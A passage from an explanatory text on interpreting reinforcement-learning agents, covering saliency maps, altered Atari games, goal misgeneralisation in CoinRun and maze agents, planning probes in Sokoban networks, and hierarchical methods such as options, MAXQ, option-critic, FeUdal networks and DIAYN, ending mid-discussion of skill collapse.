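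The team also tested their own impression that enemies light up on the maps as they come near. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the blur-based maps showed a weak relation of this kind, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. The relation nearly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies directly, which suggests that something else in the game had produced it.

The saliency map in the Breakout test may still have been accurate, since a network that treats a tunnel as special only in one part of the wall should produce a different map when the tunnel moves. The test contradicted the researchers' own general explanation that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps exploratory. Greydanus and colleagues had used them well in that role. Their Ms. Pac-Man maps showed that the agents were not tracking the ghosts, which led them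 to look for a reason. They found a likely one in the reward function, which gave zero reward for being caught rather than a penalty.

### Making the game easier

Changing the game can also test an agent without any map. But a lower score may only mean that the changed game is harder. Blüml and colleagues, whose simplified Atari games came up earlier, avoided most of this problem by choosing changes that people would find easy or barely notice.

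Atari's source code is not public, so they made the changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game ran. In Pong, they used the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed to detect when the ball was flying towards the agent. During that time, they held the opponent's paddle still by repeatedly resetting it to its previous height. This doesn't make the ball harder to return, but it breaks the link between the opponent's position and the ball's.

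They tested 32 changes to 17 games on six kinds of agent, all trained only on the normal versions. Four were deep Q-networks or later variants, and the other two, PPO and IMPALA, train a policy more directly. The table shows some of the scores, first for the normal game and then for the changed one. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, so a few extreme results don't distort it.

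| Game and change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
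| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Freeway is perhaps the most striking case. The player guides a chicken across a road, and with every car stopped the task is trivial, but the deep Q-network never got across. IMPALA handled that change well and Pong's fairly well. Even so, its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to people. To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues measured the relative change after subtracting what a random player earns:

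$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

$M$ and $R$ are the agent's score and the random score on the normal game, and $M'$ and $R'$ are the same scores on the changed game. A value of −100% means the agent has become no better than random.

About 130 people recruited online took part, at least eight for each game. They practised on the normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and the changed version for 15 minutes each. Their performance improved on 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone played the changed version last, but it can hardly explain the gap between people who improved and agents whose performance fell to zero.

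Some of the score drops need careful interpretation. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns points, so removing them also removes a source of points, and subtracting a random player's score only partly corrects for this. But fruit and the kangaroo's joey still earn points, and nothing blocks the way to them. Scores of zero therefore show that the agents had learned to fight but not to play the rest of the game. In Seaquest without enemies, three of the six kinds of agent scored zero although there were still divers to rescue, which is consistent with Emunds and colleagues' observation that agents neglected divers.

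The colour changes are harder to interpret. Every agent's score in Boxing fell to about zero when its boxer turned red, which shows that the networks could not recognise the boxer without its usual colour. Blüml and colleagues count this as reliance on a shortcut, but it may reflect a weakness in perception more than in strategy. Agents that receive object lists instead of pixels mostly withstand a change of colour, though many changes in gameplay still lower their scores sharply.

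A score also can't show which part of a network caused a failure, or how serious the failure is. The benchmark paper acknowledges that the changes have no common scale of difficulty, and that developers could train agents to pass these tests once the benchmark becomes popular.

### Two goals with the same return

An agent that plays badly on a changed game may have lost its skill, or it may be skilfully doing something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the second case, which they call goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

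In their training levels the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. Imagine a second reward function that pays 10 for reaching the end of the level and ignores the coin. On the training levels, the two pay the same amount at the same moment, whatever the agent does. Hence

$$J_{\text{coin}}(\pi) = J_{\text{end}}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

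where $J$ is the expected return. The training rule described earlier uses only the return $G_t$, so it would adjust the weights identically under either reward. No training score, however high, can reveal which goal the agent has picked up. The outcome depends on which features the network and the training algorithm happen to find easier.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random spots in new levels. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin did have some effect, since the agent missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible coin.

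"Go to the end" could mean moving right or moving to the wall. To separate these, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. However, its estimate of future return was highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. So the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts return had learned to respond to different things, neither of them the coin.

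Even a little variety in the coin's position during training helps a great deal. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

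But testers first have to suspect that position is the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a different ambiguity in a maze where the reward was a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent usually went for the gem, so it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Each such experiment separates only the goals that the testers thought of, and there may always be another goal that fits all the behaviour seen so far.

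### Inside a maze-solving network

If a network represents its goal internally, researchers might be able to find that representation instead of guessing the goal from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents sometimes still went to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks. It has 3.5 million parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as the small grid network in the previous section.

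The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, where it had to choose at some point between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the path distance from the choice point to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those same two points. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for path length, so the agent seemed more drawn to cheese that looked close, whether or not walls stood in between.

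The researchers then examined the network's internal activations. The network is convolutional, so its layers slide small filters over the whole image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, in which every position corresponds to part of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. In 11 of these channels, the researchers found that a spot of high activation followed the cheese.

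A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the agent does. To test this, the team ran the network on one maze while overwriting those 11 channels with values recorded in another. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the agent's preferred move at the choice point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. So the channels mainly influence behaviour through the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else. (Even a complete account would not reach 100%, since cheese in a new place may call for the same next move.)

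The team also tried a cruder intervention, setting a single activation in one channel to a high value. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for targets near the agent's usual route to the top-right corner. The team also removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step that the agent would head straight for the target square. On 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found.

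Mini and colleagues also recorded how the activations differ with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so. A similar edit could pull the agent towards the corner, but reversing that edit did not push the agent away. This lopsidedness surprised the researchers, who could have predicted it if they had fully understood how the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

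The six people who worked on the study picked out the channels by eye and tuned the strength of the edits by hand. They explained part of how one network represents one of its goals, at one depth. How the network finds its way around the walls is still unexplained.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed accounts so far of how a policy network chooses its moves come from work on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Good play requires looking ahead because boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

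In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent can learn to look ahead without a built-in planner. Their agent is model-free, meaning it has no separate component for predicting what its actions will do. It has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, and it runs through them three times before every move. Earlier research had found that such agents solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute. Planning could explain this, but so could other mechanisms.

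In this study, an agent counts as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. The researchers first chose two things that a planner would need to track for every square of the board. These were the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible answers for each were up, down, left, right and never.

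They then trained linear probes to read these answers from the network. A probe takes the activations $g$ at one square and computes a score for each answer $k$,

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

and the highest score wins. Each layer has 32 activations per square, so a probe with five possible answers has only 160 weights. This small size matters, because a large probe might work out the solution to the puzzle by itself. As a further check, the authors trained probes on the board position alone, and those did far worse. The network therefore held information about the agent's future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board. Giving the probes the neighbouring squares as well barely helped, so the information about a square sits at that square.

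When the probes' predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional arrow missing. Bush and colleagues could watch these paths develop as the network computed. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In one example, the network started with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one.

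A probe can also detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers altered the activations that represent the plan and found that they could steer the agent's behaviour. They also found that plans appeared in training at the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation. This agent's network therefore represents at least some of the future outcomes that explain its actions, which the return alone would not guarantee.

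Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went a step further and examined the weights that build the plans in a Sokoban network. They found that particular channels store future moves, and called these path channels. The filters that connect them encode how each move changes a position. In simplified form, suppose the channel for "push right" is active at one square. After that push the box will be one square further right, so the filter activates the next square along:

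$$h_{\text{right}}(x+1, y) \;\leftarrow\; h_{\text{right}}(x+1, y) + w\, h_{\text{right}}(x, y)$$

Each repetition extends the path by another square. Other filters extend paths backwards from the targets in the same way. Obstacles put negative values into the channels, and the filters pass these back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps so that another route can replace it, a form of backtracking. The network had also learned part of the game's transition function, though its designers had not given it a model of the game.

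This comes much closer to an explanation than a list of active units does, because people can follow the procedure it describes and predict where that procedure might fail. Taufeeque and colleagues still describe their account as partial.

### How far these methods carry

The two Sokoban studies support each other, since both found a search that runs from the boxes and the targets at once. But they share an author and a game, and their networks are of similar types. The maze and Sokoban networks are also favourable cases because their layers keep the layout of the board, so researchers can view a channel as a picture. To use a probe, researchers must guess in advance what the agent keeps track of, and a good guess for Sokoban, such as the direction in which a box leaves a given square, is of no use in Seaquest.

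Researchers have also looked for meaningful features inside the policies of other agents, as in the sparse autoencoder studies described in the previous section. But finding such features does not by itself explain how a policy computes its next move.

Calling a policy network a black box is a little misleading, because researchers can see every weight and rerun the network as often as they like with any number in it changed. But they have no easy way to tell from those numbers why the network acts as it does. A saliency map takes a few hundred extra passes through the network per frame and requires hardly any knowledge of the game, but people have to supply the explanation themselves. Changing the game can show that an explanation is wrong, provided somebody thinks of the right change. Working out a network's mechanism has taken teams of researchers, who have explained only parts of each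 network, on games much simpler than most real tasks.

Researchers also have to repeat much of that work for each new agent. Mini and colleagues found that the statistics of the agent's choices were broadly similar in more than a dozen maze networks, but a network trained from different random weights may represent the cheese in different channels.

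## How hierarchical reinforcement learning separates choosing a skill from carrying it out

It may be easier to build an agent in parts from the start than to find the parts of a trained network. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into two levels. A high-level policy chooses a skill, such as surfacing for air in Seaquest. The skill then chooses primitive actions until it ends, and the high-level policy chooses again.

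Most researchers who build such agents want faster learning, but the split could also help people understand them. We can ask why the agent chose to surface, and separately how it gets to the surface, instead of asking why the submarine went up and left. In most of these agents, though, both levels are neural networks, so we may still be unable to answer either question.

### Skills as options

The standard definition of a skill comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call it an option and define it by three components:

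$$o = \langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The internal policy $\pi$ chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. For example, the agent can start an option for opening a door only where there is a door. It then follows the internal policy to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open.

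A primitive action also counts as an option, one that always lasts one step. A high-level policy can therefore choose "surface" or a single joystick move in the same way.

With options, the current state may no longer be enough to predict the next action. The submarine might shoot at a shark while "fight" is active but swim past the same shark while "surface" is active. Sutton and colleagues note that the action depends on which option the agent is following, and therefore on earlier events. Explaining the action requires a record of the active option as well as the screen.

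The high-level policy can learn action values much as an ordinary agent does, but it has to allow for options of different lengths. If an option lasts $N$ steps, the agent discounts everything that comes afterwards by $\gamma^N$. For an agent that always picks the best available option, the value of choosing $o$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{N-1} r_{N-1} + \gamma^{N} \max_{o'} Q(s_N, o') \right]$$

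where $s_N$ is the state in which the option ends. A decision process with actions of varying length is called a semi-Markov decision process.

### An episode of Seaquest

Suppose a Seaquest agent has three options: "fight", "rescue" and "surface". "Rescue" can start only when a diver is on the screen, and it ends when the diver is aboard or out of reach. "Surface" ends when the oxygen tank is full, and "fight" ends when no enemy is close. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

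The submarine starts with a full oxygen tank and two sharks nearby. The agent chooses "fight", which lasts 60 steps (about four seconds) and earns 40 points. A diver appears, so the agent chooses "rescue" and picks up the diver after 45 steps. By now oxygen is low, but another shark is close.

If the agent fights, it will hit the shark on the tenth step and earn 20 points. The option will end after 20 steps with the tank almost empty, in a state that the agent values at 100. Surfacing will take 30 steps, earn nothing and cost the agent its diver, since it has fewer than six aboard. But it will leave the submarine with a full tank, in a state that the agent values at 400. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two options are worth

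$$Q(\text{fight}) = 0.99^{9} \times 20 + 0.99^{20} \times 100 \approx 18 + 82 = 100$$

$$Q(\text{surface}) = 0.99^{30} \times 400 \approx 296$$

The agent surfaces. A log of the episode now has just three entries: fight, rescue and surface.

However, the log doesn't show the reason for the last choice. We can guess that it was oxygen, but the network that produced the estimates of 100 and 400 may have relied on something else. The log is also readable only because the options have names, and whether they do depends on where the skills came from.

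### Skills that a programmer specifies

The most direct approach is to have a programmer say what each skill is for. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), the programmer specifies when each subtask ends, which actions or other subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward, which is an extra reward used in learning, based on how desirable each possible end state is. The agent then learns how to carry out each subtask.

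In Dietterich's example, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to collect a passenger at one of four marked places and deliver them to another. The taxi receives a reward of −1 for each action and +20 for a successful delivery. The whole task, called Root, consists of the subtasks Get and Put. Both use a third subtask, Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given place.

MAXQ splits the value of an action or subtask $a$, chosen within a larger subtask $i$, into two parts:

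$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the expected reward while $a$ runs, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the expected reward for completing $i$ afterwards. Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, and the destination is seven squares from the passenger. The trip takes ten actions, including the pick-up and the drop-off, so its value is 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ breaks this down as

$$\underbrace{-1}_{\text{move north}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{finish Navigate}} + \underbrace{(-1)}_{\text{finish Get}} + \underbrace{12}_{\text{finish Root}} = 10$$

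From an ordinary agent, we would learn only that "north" is worth 10. With the hierarchy, we can also see that the taxi is going north to reach the passenger, that one action will then complete the pick-up, and that all the positive reward comes from the delivery.

The programmer can also limit the information each subtask uses. The passenger's destination doesn't affect how to pick them up, so Get doesn't need it. If Get doesn't receive the destination, we know without studying the learned policy that the destination didn't cause a detour on the way to the passenger.

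A clearly stated goal can still be the wrong one. In another of Dietterich's examples, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. If the programmer treats both doors as equally good, the robot learns to take the nearer one, even from squares where the other door gives a shorter route to the goal. A different mistake, counting an exit from the second room as success in that room's subtask, makes the robot go back and forth forever, because from most squares a door is closer than the goal. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in complex domains.

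Dietterich's algorithm stores its values in tables. Later designs use neural networks to carry out the subtasks, so a reader can still understand each subtask's name and goal but not how the network carries it out. Emunds and colleagues' three Seaquest skills work this way.

### Skills learned from the game's reward

Writing goals by hand takes work and knowledge of the task, so researchers have tried methods that learn the skills as well. In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016), the designer specifies only the number of options. Training then adjusts each option's internal policy, its termination condition and the choice among options to increase the return.

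The least obvious part is learning when an option should end. When the agent arrives in state $s'$ with option $o$ active, its expected return is

$$U(o, s') = (1 - \beta_o(s'))\, Q(s', o) + \beta_o(s')\, V(s')$$

With probability $1 - \beta_o(s')$ the option continues, which is worth $Q(s', o)$. Otherwise the agent chooses afresh, which is worth $V(s')$. The termination gradient shows how the expected return $J$ changes with the parameters $\vartheta$ of the termination conditions:

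$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s', o} \mu(s', o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\, \big(Q(s', o) - V(s')\big)$$

The weight $\mu(s', o)$ reflects how often the agent arrives in $s'$ with $o$ active, with later arrivals counting for less. If continuing the option is worth less than choosing again, the difference in brackets is negative, and training makes the option more likely to end in $s'$. If "fight" were still running in the Seaquest state where it was worth 100 and "surface" 296, the difference would be 100 − 296 = −196, so the agent would learn to stop fighting when oxygen is low.

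But if the agent always chooses the best option, continuing can never be worth more than choosing afresh, so nothing pushes options to last longer. Bacon and colleagues found that their options tended to shrink during training. They countered this by adding 0.01 to the difference, which favours continuing when the current option is almost as good as the best one. (Skills can collapse in other ways too, as the next section describes.)

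In a grid world of four connected rooms, the learned options were most likely to end near the doorways, although nobody told the agent that doorways were useful. Agents with eight options also outscored the original deep Q-network in three of four Atari games, including Seaquest.

Bacon and colleagues also trained a Seaquest agent with just two options and found the result easy to interpret, because one option specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. But these options divide the game by direction rather than purpose. The submarine may go up for air, to reach a diver or to dodge a shark, and the log would show the same option each time. The options are also identified only by number, so the researchers had to watch the agent play to work out what each one did.

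Inside the network, all the skills also share image filters and a layer of 512 units, and each adds only a small output layer of its own. Interpreting one skill's policy is therefore about as hard as interpreting an ordinary Atari policy.

### Goals from a manager network

A high-level policy can also set goals instead of choosing from a list of skills. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), a network called the Manager sets the goals, and another called the Worker chooses the primitive actions. The Manager learns to represent the screen as a set of numbers, its state, and each goal is a direction in the space of these states.

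The Worker earns extra reward for moving the state in the direction of recent goals:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the Manager's description of the state, $g_t$ is its goal, and $c$ is 10 steps in the main experiments. The cosine is 1 if the state has moved exactly in the direction of the goal, 0 if at a right angle to it, and −1 if in the opposite direction.

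Vezhnevets and colleagues train the Manager on how the state actually changed over the ten steps after it set a goal. If the return was better than expected, training turns the goal towards that change, and if it was worse, away from it. They chose this over training both networks together as one large network on the game's reward, because the goals would then have been ordinary internal numbers with no meaning of their own. With their method, a goal is at least a prediction about which way the state should move, and we can check whether it moved that way.

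To find out what goals meant in Seaquest, the researchers recorded some during play, then held one fixed for a whole episode and mapped where the submarine went. Different goals sent it to different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for oxygen. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, some goals in the first room matched useful places such as a ladder and the key.

These results are more meaningful than "up" and "down", but people had to label them after running the agent. In normal play the Manager sets a new goal at every step and the Worker responds to the sum of the most recent ones, so holding one goal fixed for an entire episode is artificial. The Worker also receives the game's own reward, so it may depart from the goal when doing so earns more of that reward. Removing the game's reward from the Worker would have made the goals a better guide to its behaviour,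 but scores were lower when the researchers tried this.

Hierarchy greatly improved play in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Seaquest the best agent was an ordinary recurrent network trained to give more weight to immediate rewards.

### Skills discovered without a reward

An agent can also learn skills before it is given a task. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, a method that trains skills to be distinguishable from one another. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill $z$ at random and follows it throughout. A second network, the discriminator, predicts from each state which skill is active, and the agent earns reward when the prediction is correct.

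The full objective is

$$F = I(S; Z) + H[A \mid S] - I(A; Z \mid S) = H[Z] - H[Z \mid S] + H[A \mid S, Z]$$

$S$, $A$ and $Z$ stand for the state, action and skill. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the second form, $H[Z]$ is as large as possible because the agent draws every skill equally often. Making $H[Z \mid S]$ small makes the skill easier to identify from the state. The last term, $H[A \mid S, Z]$, favours skills that act as randomly as they can while remaining recognisable, which makes them more distinct.

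In training, the first two terms become a reward at each step:

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With eight skills, $p(z)$ is 1/8. If the discriminator can only guess, the reward is 0. If it gives the correct skill a probability of one half, the reward is log 4, or 1.39, and if it is certain, log 8, or 2.08. As *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) points out, the average reward therefore estimates the logarithm of the effective number of skills. Researchers still build on this objective, for example in *VendiRL* (2025).

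With no other reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a high-level policy to choose among the finished skills, running each for a fixed number of steps. This policy learned to jump hurdles with the cheetah and to visit a series of points with the ant, and did better than several non-hierarchical methods.

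DIAYN trains skills so that it is easy to tell which one is active. But Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a skill can be recognisable without being meaningful, because even a slight difference between states is enough to tell two skills apart. They also work out the best pair of skills for an empty square grid, ignoring the preference for random actions. One skill can stay in the top half and the other in the bottom half, but dividing the grid into left and right halves scores equally well, so the division the agent learns may be an accident of training.

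A designer can limit how skills can differ by showing the discriminator only part of the state. For the ant, the team showed it only the centre of mass, so skills had to differ in where the ant went rather than how it held its legs. This improved performance on the navigation task, and it meant the researchers knew in advance what kind of difference to expect between skills.

### Why hierarchy helps performance

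If agents needed meaningful skills to play well, training for return would tend to produce those skills. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze or pushes blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress.

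Hierarchy might make it easier to learn from experience, or it might improve exploration by leading the agent to try more useful behaviour. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers trained an ordinary "shadow" agent alongside a hierarchical one. The shadow agent chose every primitive action itself, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. If learning required high-level actions, the shadow agent should have failed even with that data.

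It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. It needed multi-step rewards, meaning it learned from the sum of the next few rewards instead of just one, but any ordinary agent can use these.

The team then removed the hierarchy. In one version, five ordinary agents took turns controlling the robot, each for several steps at a time. In another, control switched between an agent that pursued the task and one that walked to random places. Each version matched the hierarchical agents on all but one task.

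| Claimed benefit of hierarchy | Did it matter on these tasks? |
|---|---|
| Learning from actions that last several steps | Only through multi-step rewards |
| Learning from more meaningful actions | No |
| Exploring over longer stretches of time | Yes, for ordinary agents too |
| Exploring with more meaningful actions | Yes, for ordinary agents too |

This weakens the hope that training for return will produce readable skills. On these tasks, a flat policy could perform about as well as a hierarchical one once it had good experience to learn from, so training for return did little to keep the skills meaningful.

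Nachum and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. All their skills ran for a fixed number of steps, they tested only a few designs, and they didn't test whether skills learned on one task help with another.

*Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), lists exploration as only one benefit of hierarchy, along with working out which decisions led to a reward, reusing skills in new tasks, and planning. The two accounts are compatible, because the 2019 experiments could not detect the benefit of reuse. The overview also describes how a poorly chosen set of skills can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a door that sticks.

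Klissarov and colleagues treat interpretability as a separate benefit, and say that only some hierarchical methods provide it. They give the example of a robot whose behaviour is much easier to follow as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" than as forces at its joints. However, people give skills names like these, whereas an option-critic agent would output a label such as "option 3" and a feudal network would output a list of numbers.

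### Skills inside sequence models

More recently, researchers have looked for skills inside networks that learn by imitation. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) started with sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. These models predicted expert agents' next actions from recordings of the agents' behaviour.

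In one environment, the experts moved around a 7-by-7 grid and stepped on coloured squares in a set order. The colours always came in the same four pairs, so reaching a given pair was a natural subgoal. The recordings contained no rewards or information about the subgoals. Linear probes like those in the Sokoban work could still identify the current subgoal from the model's activations, with confidence that grew as the expert's behaviour gave more evidence.

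The researchers then froze the model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which changes the activations halfway through the model. It does so according to a code $z_t$, a short list of numbers that it updates by

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

where $\tilde{z}_t$ is a newly proposed code. If the switch $\beta_t$ is near 0, the old code stays in place, and if it is near 1, the new one replaces it. The switch therefore works much like an option's termination condition. The metacontroller also learned by predicting the experts' actions, and during this stage it had access to the whole recording, including what came later.

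After training, the switch was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it jumped to 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. The training objective did not directly reward rare switching, whereas option-critic had needed an extra term to encourage it. The codes corresponded to behaviours such as "go to blue" and worked in new layouts.

Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to choose the codes for a longer task, in which the agent had to visit twelve squares in a new order and received a single reward at the end. When the original model chose actions one by one, it had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Choosing among codes led to a high success rate.

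Better exploration was only part of the reason. A version that picked a new code at every step also succeeded fairly often at first, compared with the other methods, but did not improve. So longer-lasting choices also helped the agent learn from its successes in this case, which Nachum and colleagues had not found on their tasks.

Freezing the original model was essential. When the researchers trained it together with the metacontroller, the switch operated only once in most settings, at the beginning, and later reinforcement learning almost never succeeded. The model seems to have formed the subgoals while learning to imitate the experts, and the metacontroller used them.

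Kobayashi and colleagues hope that metacontrollers will help people interpret larger models, but they caution that their experiments were tightly controlled. The recordings consisted entirely of behaviour built from a few subgoals, so there was a clear structure to find. The researchers also knew the true subgoals and could compare the switches and codes with them. A game like Seaquest has no known list of true subgoals, so somebody would have to watch the agent play to work out what each code means.

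## Why learned skills overlap, collapse or control several things at once

Watching an agent play can reveal what its skills mean only if the skills differ in some way worth naming, and learned skills often don't. Papers tend to discuss several distinct failures together, sometimes under the word "entangled".

Suppose again that a Seaquest agent has three learned skills. In skill collapse, one skill runs for the whole game or every skill lasts a single step, so the hierarchy serves no purpose. In overlap, the agent switches regularly between skills that do much the same thing. In entangled control, the skills do different things, but switching between them changes several parts of the game at once, such as the submarine's depth, the direction it faces and the number of enemies left. Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others.

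### Why return permits collapse

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) describes how options can collapse by shrinking to a single step or growing to cover the whole task. The agent is then back to reinforcement learning without a hierarchy, because a one-step option is a primitive action and an option that covers the whole task is an ordinary policy.

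Training for return doesn't stop skills from overlapping, collapsing or controlling several things at once, because an agent doesn't need skills to play optimally. Klissarov and colleagues note that primitive actions alone can always represent an optimal policy. In Seaquest, for example, a hierarchy could put an optimal policy inside a single option that never ends, assign one joystick setting to each of 18 options and choose again at every step, or copy the optimal policy into every option and switch between them at random. All three hierarchies would earn the highest possible return, and separate "fight", "rescue" and "surface" skills could at best equal them.

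In practice, training often drifts towards one of the useless arrangements. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) warns that options trained to maximise return will tend to disappear in the long run. Harb, Bacon and colleagues saw this in Atari games in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), where the average probability of an option ending rose quickly to 100% unless they discouraged it.

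The opposite collapse, into one dominant option, has a different cause. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, point out that when one option looks slightly better in a state, the agent uses it there and so improves only that option. The others fall further behind before the agent has tried them enough to judge them. Hyun, Choi and Kwak (2019), in *Disentangling Options with Hellinger Distance Regularizer*, counted how often agents with four options used each one. In the runs they reported on two Atari games, one option was active 100% of the time in Seaquest and 99.5% in Asterix.

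### What the extra options were doing

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) examined what option-critic's learned termination rule contributes if return does not reward options for lasting. It used the same four-room grid as Bacon and colleagues, where agents with more options reach the goal faster. Researchers had taken this result as evidence that longer-lasting skills are valuable.

The grid has only 104 free squares, so Liu and Jing could calculate the correct moves in each one. They trained 350 agents for each condition in their main experiments, then froze them and switched off random moves within options. They calculated the average number of steps to the goal from the frozen policies, with a cap of 1,000.

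They first worked out that training for return pushes the termination rule towards continuing an option only if that is worth more than choosing again. It never is when the agent always picks the best option. So if the high-level policy and the termination rule use the same value estimates, every option ends at every step.

The estimates can differ if the high-level policy sometimes tries an option because it has little data on it, and the termination rule can then do harm. In one of Liu and Jing's constructed examples, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad one always gives 1/2. With probability 1/16, the good option gives 0 on its first two trials. Its estimated value is then 0, so whenever the high-level policy would switch back to it, the termination rule keeps the bad option running. The agent never gets the experience that would correct this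 estimate. In other examples the same rule prevents wasteful exploration, so it is unreliable but not always harmful.

Liu and Jing then forced every option to end after one step. If longer-lasting behaviour explained the benefit of extra options, that benefit should have vanished. In the version of the task where each step carries a penalty of 1, agents with one, two, four and eight options normally took 962, 821, 377 and 117 steps. With one-step options, they took 963, 822, 384 and 122. These differences are within statistical noise.

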